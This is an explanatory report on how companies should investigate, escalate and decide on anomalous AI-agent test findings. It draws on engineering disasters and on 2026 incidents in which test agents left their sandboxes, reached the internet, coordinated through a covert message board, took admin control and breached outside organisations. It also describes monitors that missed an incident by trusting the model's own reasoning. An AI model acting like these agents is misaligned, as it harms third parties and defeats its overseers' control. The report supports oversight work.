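Blinding may fail in a small team because the reviewer could recognise the 6 well-known logs whatever the folders are called. It also does not help with a fault that nobody has thought of. The case for blinding comes mainly from physics, and nobody seems to have measured its effect on the testing of AI agents. Containment should never wait for a blinded review. A company can block the agent's access to other folders today and let the reviewer take until Thursday.

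### A procedure for the 6 runs

A fair investigation gives the team lead's explanation a chance to succeed and a chance to fail. It takes five steps.

1. Name the suspected fault. Nobody can test "the logger is unreliable". An engineer can test the claim that the logger sometimes attaches the wrong folder name when two files open at the same moment.
2. Write down what the fault predicts, before looking. This one should appear in tasks with many simultaneous openings, and it should affect a simple script as often as an AI agent. If the agent is really leaving its folder, the failures should gather in tasks where it lacks a file that it needs.
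3. Test the prediction with an independent tool. The computer's operating system can keep its own record of every file opened, which does not pass through the harness.
4. Apply the same scrutiny to good news. A logger that can attach the wrong folder name can also make a forbidden opening look permitted. If the team lead is right, the 394 clean runs are in doubt as well, and someone should compare a sample of them with the independent record.
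5. Keep the finding open until somebody shows that the fault produced it. The engineers repair the logger and rerun the same tasks. The false entries should disappear, and the operating system's record should agree.

The third step needs a lot of data. If the agent opens 50 files in each of 400 runs, it makes 20,000 openings, so six wrong entries are an error rate of 0.03 per cent. If a script opened 100 files and the logger recorded them all correctly, that would be very weak evidence that the logger was reliable. By the rule of three, the engineers need about 10,000 known openings to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that rare. A script can do this in minutes, but the test is valid only if it imitates the conditions of the real runs.

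A hurried team is most likely to skip the fifth step. Most software has faults, so it is easy to find one in the logger, but that does not show that the fault caused these six entries. Failing to reproduce the finding is not grounds for closing it either. If the release date arrives before the finding is explained, the team should report it to the executive as unexplained, and she can use the threshold to decide what to do. Someone other than the team lead should have the authority to close the finding.

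### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia accident is a non-AI example in which engineers had an alarming result from a model and a plausible reason to discount it. On January 16, 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had grown used to it.

While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers from NASA and its contractors estimated the damage with a model called Crater. It predicted that the foam had cut deeper than the full thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The engineers doubted this because Crater, which they called conservative, had usually overestimated the depth of damage in past tests.

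That was true of the tests, but the largest pieces tested measured about 3 cubic inches, and the engineers estimated this one at 1,920. They were applying a correction learned from small fragments to a block about 640 times as large. Nobody knew whether Crater would overestimate or underestimate the damage at that size.

The slide that summarised the analysis for managers was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The difference in size appeared at the bottom, in small type. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced a critique of the slide by the information designer Edward Tufte, and agreed that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were in danger.

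Photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes could have provided an independent check. Engineers asked for them several times, but managers did not pursue the requests. The shuttle broke up on February 1 as it returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Crater was only partly right, because the fatal hole was probably in the hard panels along the wing's leading edge, not in the tiles. But the engineers did not need an accurate model to justify taking a photograph. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough. With so much at stake, even a small probability of fatal damage would have justified such an easy check.

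### The ozone hole

The discovery of the ozone hole is another non-AI case. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey used ground measurements to show that the ozone layer over Antarctica had been thinning sharply each spring. NASA had a satellite that measured ozone over the whole planet. According to a popular legend, its software had deleted the low readings as obvious errors, so NASA missed the hole until the British found it.

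The software flagged very low readings as suspect but kept them. The NASA scientists later said that in 1984 they noticed many flags over Antarctica from the previous October. They reasonably wondered whether their instrument was failing. A second instrument on the satellite also gave low values, but a ground station at the South Pole had reported nearly normal ones, which turned out to be wrong. The scientists were preparing to present their results when the British paper appeared.

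The true story of the ozone hole is more useful to a company than the legend. The flag worked as it should, because it marked the data as doubtful without removing them. The delay came partly from an independent check that was itself faulty, so anyone following a rule that one check is enough to dismiss a finding would have dismissed the ozone hole. Farman's group was better placed because it had two ground instruments that agreed and records going back to 1957.

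### Faster-than-light neutrinos

Sometimes an unexpected finding is a tooling error. Another non-AI example comes from OPERA, a physics experiment in Italy. In September 2011, its physicists announced that neutrinos, which are particles with very little mass, had travelled 730 kilometres through the ground from the CERN laboratory and arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. According to the theory of relativity, nothing can travel faster than light. The physicists had already looked for a mistake for months, and they asked others to help find it.

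The long pulses of neutrinos from CERN were one suspected source of error, because they made the starting time uncertain. So CERN sent very short pulses instead, and the neutrinos still seemed to arrive early. This ruled out pulse length as the cause, but the repeat used the same clocks and cables, so it reproduced the error. Early in 2012 the team traced most of the effect to a badly connected optical cable in the timing system. A faulty clock had partly offset the error. In March, ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same underground laboratory, found that neutrinos arrived at the expected time.

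The OPERA physicists were right to suspect their equipment when neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, because a century of evidence supported relativity. Even so, they did not dismiss the result until they had found the faulty cable and measured the delay it caused. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI agents stay within the folders assigned to them. The physicists could also spend six months investigating, because no customer was waiting for the result and nobody would be harmed if it was true.

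### Anthropic, Meta and Google

A tooling error and a real problem can both be present, although the probability calculation treats them as alternatives. The logger might have produced four of the six entries in error, while the agent really did leave its folder in the other two runs. Something similar happened on a larger scale in cybersecurity tests in 2026.

Irregular, a company that runs tests for several AI developers, mistakenly left test machines connected to the internet. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google then gained access to the systems of real organisations. The test was faulty, but the models also did things their developers did not want.

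Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing old test logs, not through its routine monitoring. It began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had breached Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30. The incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the incidents themselves.

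In that first account, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, and in their written reasoning the models described the real systems as part of a simulation. This explanation is comfortable for an AI company because it puts most of the blame on a test setup that a supplier had built. It was also plausible, and the company had spent only a week investigating.

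If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should stop it. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the models from points in the original logs and changing the evidence they saw. In the most worrying incident, clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model, Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had continued after recognising that its target was real, but it was much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

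By August 31 Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as only operational failures. In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they said. It now described the models as reckless and biased in their reading of the evidence. It also found that one of its newer monitoring programs would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the program accepted the model's own reasoning that nothing was real. A check that relies on the model's account is not independent of the model, just as a second test harness is not an independent check if it uses the same logger as the first.

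A third model had stopped after identifying its target as real, and in July Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism. The researchers also tested this result by rerunning the log from different points. The model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The review of old logs was itself faulty, because its automated search missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering records for METR, the outside evaluator. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The company then searched about 481 million logs and found nothing else as serious. These are Anthropic's findings about its own models, published before METR had completed its investigation, but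 a company has little reason to invent a correction that makes it look worse.

The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and outsiders still don't know whether anyone saw a warning sign earlier. In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether its staff or Irregular's had noticed odd network traffic before July 23. He asked because a team at OpenAI had observed unauthorised communication by OpenAI's own models in late May and had not escalated it. He complained that Anthropic had not answered when he first asked.

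In early August, Meta acknowledged an incident that the news site The Information had already reported (Fortune, 2026). Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, that the model had then exploited a weakness in another company's service, and that Meta was investigating (quoted in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026). It would not give further details of what the model did (NPR, 2026). An outsider can therefore confirm the tooling error but cannot judge the model's behaviour. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse when so much was at stake.

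Google's incidents happened in May. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that it had notified the relevant AI companies in late July. Google confirmed three incidents on September 18, about seven weeks after that notice and after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests, so the fault lay partly in the arrangement between the companies and not only in a machine setting.

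Google informed the three organisations. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that it also informed the authorities. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that the company saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended.

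The model stopped all three times, which is encouraging, but three is a small number, and the model had already entered the systems before it stopped. Anthropic was also reassured when a model stopped, until its researchers reran the log. In its reported statements, Google doesn't mention similar reruns, which would show whether its model stops reliably or stopped three times by chance.

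## Deciding who must be told and how fast

A proper investigation of the 6 runs takes days, and the engineer should tell someone before it is finished. If the agent does leave its folder, it may do so again in tonight's tests. An escalation rule sets in advance who must be told about such a finding, how soon, and who may stop the tests in the meantime.

### What an escalation rule has to settle

Most escalation rules sort findings into severity levels, which determine who must be told and how fast. Each level needs a trigger that an engineer can recognise without judging how important the finding is, such as "the log shows the agent opening a file outside its folder". "A serious safety concern" doesn't work as a trigger, because a tired engineer can decide that the concern isn't serious.

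Each level also needs an owner, a named person who has to act, with a deputy for nights and weekends. If the engineer posts her finding in a channel that forty colleagues read, each of them can assume somebody else is dealing with it. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents recommends naming an owner and setting escalation triggers for each stage of the response. It also recommends grading severity by where the system is used and whom it affects, as well as by technical measures.

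There should be one time limit for telling the owner about the finding and another for the owner to decide what to do. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026) expects managers to "promptly escalate issues". A manager who waits three weeks can still believe he was prompt, but he would know he had missed a one-hour limit.

The power to stop a test and the power to restart it should belong to different people. Whoever is on duty needs to be able to stop a test without asking permission, because a mistaken stop usually wastes only a few hours of computing. A restart can wait for someone more senior who is not responsible for the schedule and who has seen the reason for the stop.

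### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing research models as agents, many of them on isolated machines that were supposed to have no internet access. The agents began using an internal store of software packages as a message board to leave one another notes. OpenAI's technical report, in which the company describes its own conduct, gives the fullest account of what staff noticed. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately.

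Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet when they were not allowed to. The technical report does not name the team or identify anyone the team told.

On June 27 a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which software tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They found that the agents were using the software store both as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

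Late on July 4 the agents' heavy activity knocked the store out of service. Responders investigating the next day found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They treated this as a security compromise, took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. On July 6 OpenAI told the store's developer about it. But according to the technical report, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detection and response.

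Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19 another alert led OpenAI's security staff back to the software store. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of its breach. That day OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on July 21 it announced its involvement.

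The breach began 46 days after the observation in May and 14 days after the alert of June 27. All three alerts came at a weekend, the second on the Sunday after Independence Day. OpenAI does not say whether the timing affected who was on call, but it is a good reason for a company to check its weekend rota first.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26, accepting slightly more blame in one than in the other. In the technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have" done so.

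### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

The warnings may have failed because nobody recognised what they meant, nobody was responsible for acting on them, or deadline pressure overrode them. More than one of these may be true.

OpenAI's accounts mostly suggest that staff failed to recognise the problem. The company writes that when the tests resumed, staff did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access meant for containing the agents, and that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. This is a convincing explanation of the response on July 5. Security staff found what looked like a break-in and responded as they would to any other, by closing the gap and changing the keys. They did not address why test agents had sought control in the first place.

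It is less convincing for the earlier dates. The team in late May knew that the agents were not supposed to be on the internet, and the responders on June 27 understood what the message board was for. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew about the internet access in late May. It was one team that knew, and the purpose of an escalation rule is to make sure such information reaches the rest of the company.

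Staff may also have grown used to such behaviour. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. NASA's managers had similarly grown used to falling foam before the loss of Columbia.

The public record does not show what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27. They may have reasonably assumed that a test of hacking would set off a hacking alarm. They may have doubted their authority to stop another team's run, or somebody may have told them it was urgent. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, so it matters that OpenAI has not published the answer.

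The evidence that nobody was responsible for the problem is stronger. Responders identified the message board on June 27, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know it existed. If one person had been responsible for strange behaviour by agents, she would have heard about the May observation, the June alert and the July outage, and could have seen that they were connected. The technical report also omits whom the on-call staff advised and who approved the restart on July 7.

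OpenAI's planned repairs specify which teams must respond to an incident and who may pause, isolate or restart a system. The repairs do not prove what went wrong, but they also suggest that decision rights were probably unclear.

The evidence of deadline pressure comes mainly from what employees have told reporters. On September 29 the New York Times described emails in which two employees had warned top executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new security protocols. They also said that staff had raised similar concerns for months and that executives had dismissed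 these concerns or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The reporters saw the messages themselves, which is better evidence than memory alone. But outsiders cannot read the full exchange, and the newspaper acknowledges in its article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

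The emails help explain why the alarms were weak. OpenAI had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. The Decoder also cites four people who told Reuters that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

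The emails do not show that a deadline influenced the advice of June 27. The research model that caused most of the damage was never meant for release, so no launch date depended on it directly. However, the same tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a commercial model family. The quick restart on July 7 may have been due to hurry or to a belief that the repairs had worked. Most likely, pressure left OpenAI with too few alarms, and unclear responsibility kept the ones it had from reaching anyone who could connect them.

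### The Babcock & Wilcox memos

In a case from outside AI, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised a danger more than a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and described it clearly to managers, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. The company had supplied the reactors there and a similar one at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In September 1977 a valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A rising gauge reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps. The reactor was running at low power, and the mistake did no serious harm.

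On November 1 an engineer named Joseph Kelly wrote to several managers, suggesting that the company tell its customers when to leave the pumps running. A colleague in the department that dealt with customers replied that the operators had acted correctly, given their training. Kelly then went to Bert Dunn, who managed the analysis of emergency cooling. In February 1978 Dunn warned in writing that the same mistake at full power could well have exposed the core and damaged the fuel, and he called this a very serious matter.

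Dunn worked out new instructions with the customer department and thought the question was settled. But some of the department's staff worried that leaving the pumps on could overfill the system and damage it. In August their manager passed this concern to another department, which treated it as routine. By March 28, 1979, Babcock & Wilcox still had not sent out any new instructions. That day a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators cut back the emergency pumps, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

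The customer department had a legitimate technical objection that needed a ruling, but no one person was responsible for making it, and there was no deadline. Dunn could reasonably think the customer department was dealing with his warning, while the department was waiting for somebody else.

A company can guard against this by keeping a finding open until its owner confirms in writing what they have done, and by automatically sending it up a level if they miss the deadline. A 30-day deadline would have sent Dunn's warning to a more senior manager in March 1978, a year before the accident. A register of open findings would have let OpenAI's responders on July 5 look up what their colleagues had learned on June 27.

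### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI is adding to its safety incident plan a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by a model that its developers did not intend. The planned triggers include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. An engineer can recognise all of these in a log without deciding how dangerous the model is. OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it described them in August.

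OpenAI had already changed the rule for its most severe alerts. The monitoring software now pages responders at any hour, and they may end the experiment. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On June 27 the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because the alert was real.

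The software has a separate 30-minute target for notifying staff, so a run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone met their time limits. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

In October OpenAI reported that it had replayed the recorded activity from July through its expanded monitoring. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. By then OpenAI knew what to look for, and a new incident may look different. The replay also tested only the alarm, not how staff would respond to it. Counting back 30 hours from the breach puts the replay's alert at around July 9, about twelve days after a real alert that staff had investigated and set aside. An earlier alarm would not have helped if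 the people who received it had given the same advice.

A real case in September is better evidence. During training, a model used a misconfiguration to reach the live internet. Business Today reports that the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. But DT Next reports that a retrospective review in the same month found other instances of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected. The speed of the alerts therefore doesn't indicate how many incidents the monitoring misses.

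OpenAI also lets any employee report such cases, through a process it announced on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Staff who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take it to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*.

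The time limits in the process apply to telling the public. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes that complex cases have no fixed timetable. These generally include cases that involve other organisations, so the slowest category is also the most likely to include incidents that have harmed somebody. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it does not have to.

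Even these limits would be a large improvement. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework dated from October 2025, about eleven months before publication. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". But a disclosure process cannot stop a test, so an engineer who sees an agent on the internet needs the 30-minute rule. She also needs to know that the rule covers what she sees herself as well as what the software flags.

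### Telling the people affected

An escalation rule also has to cover people outside the company. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model searching for answers during an evaluation got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing old tests after the Hugging Face breach. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, the company emailed the government on September 10 at a publicly available address. That was 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out.

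OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his explanation that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI said the model had not reached any personal health records.

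Another reason Kwon gave, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, was that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts, when they should have gone to ministers as well. A severity level could have settled whom to tell. If "an agent has entered a government's systems" requires a call to a named official, the engineer who finds the breach does not have to judge its political importance.

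An organisation affected by a breach often needs to act before anyone has all the facts, for example by changing its passwords or saving logs it would otherwise delete. The time limit for notifying it should therefore run from the moment the company has reason to suspect a breach. The first notice may turn out to be wrong, but the company can state plainly what it does not yet know.

Kwon said OpenAI now notifies people even when it does not fully understand what happened. By his account, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case from a company under heavy public scrutiny, but it shows that fast notice was possible.

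US law does little to make companies report AI incidents. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* argues that the breach probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York law. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would welcome. A company that no such law covers must write its own rule for whom to tell externally.

### A severity table for the 6 runs

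The hypothetical company could use a table like this one. The time limits are illustrative, because nobody has measured which ones work best.

| Level | What somebody has seen | Who must hear, and how soon | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wrong answer or a fault in the harness, with no sign that the agent crossed a boundary | Team lead, in the next weekly update | It continues |
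| 2 | The agent tried to cross a boundary and failed | Team lead and safety reviewer, by the end of the next working day | It continues with extra logging |
| 3 | A log shows the agent crossing a boundary inside the company's own test systems | Safety officer on duty, within 1 hour; head of research and internal audit, within 24 hours | The duty officer pauses it unless someone shows within 30 minutes that the log is wrong |
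| 4 | A log shows the agent reaching systems or data that belong to anybody else | Duty officer, at once; chief executive and chair of the board committee, within 4 hours; the owner of the systems, within 24 hours | The duty officer stops it and all similar runs |

The 6 runs are level 3 because the log shows the agent opening files outside its folder, and they stay at level 3 even though the team lead suspects the logger is wrong. Basing the level on the log means that the team lead, who has a release date to meet, does not control the grading. If level 3 required a confirmed crossing, the finding would stay at level 1 until someone tested the logger, and the team lead would decide when that happened.

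Suppose the engineer notices the 6 runs at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday. The duty officer hears about them by 4 p.m. and pauses the agent's tests by 4:30, since nobody can prove in half an hour that the logger is at fault. By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, the head of research and the internal auditors also know. The release is still twelve or thirteen days away, which leaves time to set up a second harness and an independent record of the files. Under the company's old habits, the finding might have been reported only in the team lead's weekly update during that time.

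In addition to using the table, the company should let anyone raise a grade but only someone outside the release team lower one, and they must write down why. The worst run sets the grade for the whole group, so if one of the 6 runs opened a customer's real passwords, the finding is level 4. Three findings of the same kind within two months should all move up a level, even if each seemed minor when it came in.

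This table would have put the internet access that OpenAI's team saw in late May at level 4, and the June 27 alert at level 3 or higher. That is weak evidence for the table, because anyone writing one after July 2026 knows which events it needs to rate as serious. A company can test its own table more fairly by giving ten old findings to several engineers who did not work on them and checking whether they choose the same levels.

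### The cost of too many alarms

A table that catches everything will also catch many things that do not matter. Suppose the company runs its agent 10,000 times a day and the agent crosses a boundary in one run. The monitoring software catches every real crossing but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of ordinary runs. The duty officer gets about 101 alarms a day, of which one is real. At half an hour each, they would take about 50 hours to investigate. He will start to close alarms after a glance, and he may close the real one too because it looks much like the rest.

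If the engineers cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, he gets about 11 alarms a day and can investigate them all in five and a half hours. But stricter software usually misses more real crossings. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, the company will miss one every five days on average.

The duty officer's attention is much scarcer than computing time, so lost computing time is seldom the main problem with pausing a run. If a half-hour pause costs $500 and a missed problem would cost $10 million, the threshold from the decision about delay justifies pausing even when the chance that the alarm is real is only 1 in 20,000. But if software pauses a hundred runs a day, one person can't think carefully about every alarm.

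OpenAI's experience with its own coding agents suggests that the number of alerts can be manageable. AI News reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions over about five months. Around 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and many of those came from staff deliberately provoking the agents. Coding is easier to monitor than cybersecurity testing, though, because a coding agent is not supposed to attack anything. In a test like ExploitGym, the agents are instructed to hack, so the monitor has to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones.

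The same monitor raised no alerts at its highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare, high-stakes behaviour such as coherent scheming. This may mean that no such behaviour occurred, or that the trigger is too narrow. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so a responder could have argued that they were not scheming. If the trigger is instead an observable event, such as an agent entering another company's systems, responders don't have to debate the agent's motive during an emergency.

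Companies can reduce the load without raising the threshold for alarms. They can combine all the alarms from one run into a single notification, and have automated reviewers check each alarm before it reaches a person. OpenAI's expanded system is layered in this way. If a second reviewer removed 90 per cent of the false alarms in the example, the duty officer would get 11 alarms a day instead of 101. The reviewer must not rely on the agent's own account of what it was doing, a mistake one of Anthropic's monitors made.

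Severity levels help here too, because only level 3 and 4 alarms need to wake anybody. If false level 3 alarms wake the duty officer every night, the engineers should repair the fault that causes them. Reclassifying the alarms as level 2 would be quicker, but it would also hide real crossings.

A non-specialist manager can check whether the whole arrangement works by holding drills, because if a fake finding sits in someone's inbox for days, a real one probably would too. Once a month, without warning, an engineer from another team plants a fake log that shows the agent leaving its folder. The manager then records how long the finding takes to reach the duty officer, whether the officer pauses the run, and whether the head of research hears within a day.

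## Deciding whether to continue under a deadline

Suppose the company has handled the 6 runs well. The duty officer paused the tests, the executive heard within a day, and an engineer repeated the test on a second harness, where the agent again appeared to leave its folder. By the earlier arithmetic, the chance that the problem is real is now about 69 per cent. The team lead still thinks both logs are wrong, but he can't prove it by tomorrow morning, when the company has promised to deliver the agent to its customers.

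### What happens if nobody can prove anything

The company should name the person who makes this decision long before it arises. That person also needs to know the default, meaning what happens if people still disagree about the evidence when time runs out. Whoever wants to depart from the default carries the burden of proof. If the default is to delay, for example, the team lead has to show that the agent stays in its folder, and the engineer does not have to show that it leaves.

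Suppose the executive wants to be 95 per cent sure before she departs from the default. The evidence gives a 69 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe and a 31 per cent chance that it is safe, so neither the engineer's case for delay nor the team lead's case for release meets her standard. The default therefore determines whether the agent is released or delayed. In most disputes just before a release, the evidence will fall short of 95 per cent either way, since nobody has had time to collect more.

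The company can use the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*), which was about 2 per cent for this agent, to decide whether to release or wait by default. If missing a real problem would do far more harm than a delay, the people who want to release should have to justify it, but for a problem as minor as a misspelt menu, the people who want to wait should have to justify the delay.

A company can write down a cautious default and still reverse it in conversation. For example, asking "Can you prove that it's really leaving the folder?" puts the burden of proof on the engineer, even though it sounds like ordinary caution.

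### The Challenger launch

The burden shifted in this way during a single phone call before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, spoke to NASA managers about the next morning's launch. Forecasters expected a freezing night. Rubber O-rings sealed each booster's joints against hot gas, and the engineers feared that the cold would make the rings too stiff to seal the joints in time.

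On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and more soot had blown past them than on any other flight. In laboratory tests, a ring took 2.4 seconds to regain contact with the metal at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not done so after ten minutes. The engineers expected the seals to be at about 29°F in the morning and recommended against launching below 53°F.

Their case had gaps. Soot had also passed the seals on a launch at 75°F, and nobody could say at what temperature a joint would fail. The engineers' charts also concentrated on the flights with damage. A presidential commission led by William Rogers later added the undamaged ones. Only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged seals, compared with all 4 of the flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with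 damage is

(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.3 per cent.

The calculation benefits from hindsight, because the commission knew where to divide the flights. But a manager with no knowledge of rockets could have asked to see the data from the flights on which nothing went wrong.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, disputed the data and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Another NASA manager said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, but would not go against it. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw it was making no difference. The most senior manager present told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers,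 including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night he was trying to prove that the booster would not work, and he couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The senior officials who gave the final permission to launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

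The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22 per cent at the engineers' estimated failure rate and 0.025 per cent at management's. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68. An engineer and a manager whose risk estimates differ by a factor of a thousand can reach opposite decisions even if they agree about the consequences of a delay.

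Feynman also criticised NASA for treating the fact that earlier flights had survived as proof of safety. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three, although the designers had not meant the rings to burn at all.

### Did the managers gamble, or had they stopped seeing the danger?

One explanation is that the managers knowingly traded safety for the schedule. NASA had promised frequent flights and had already postponed this launch several times, and Thiokol was negotiating a new contract with NASA. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer, against the views of its own engineers.

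The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She described a normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from a standard because nothing terrible has followed. The joints had not behaved as designed since tests in the 1970s. Each time damage appeared, engineers and managers analysed it, decided that the backup seal left enough margin, and widened what they would accept. They did this openly, in the reviews that NASA required. In Vaughan's account, the managers were following NASA's rules on the night of the call, including the expectation that engineers would support objections with numbers.

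The two explanations predict different things and call for different remedies:

| | The managers gambled | Deviance had become normal |
|---|---|---|
| What managers privately believe | The risk is high | The risk is acceptable |
| When they accept bad findings | Mostly near a deadline | In quiet months too |
| What the records look like | Vague or incomplete | Full, with a reason for every exception |
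| What engineers accepted earlier | Less than their managers | Much the same as their managers |
| Remedy | Give the decision to someone with no stake in the schedule, and punish concealment | Fix limits in advance, count the exceptions, and bring in reviewers who have not got used to them |

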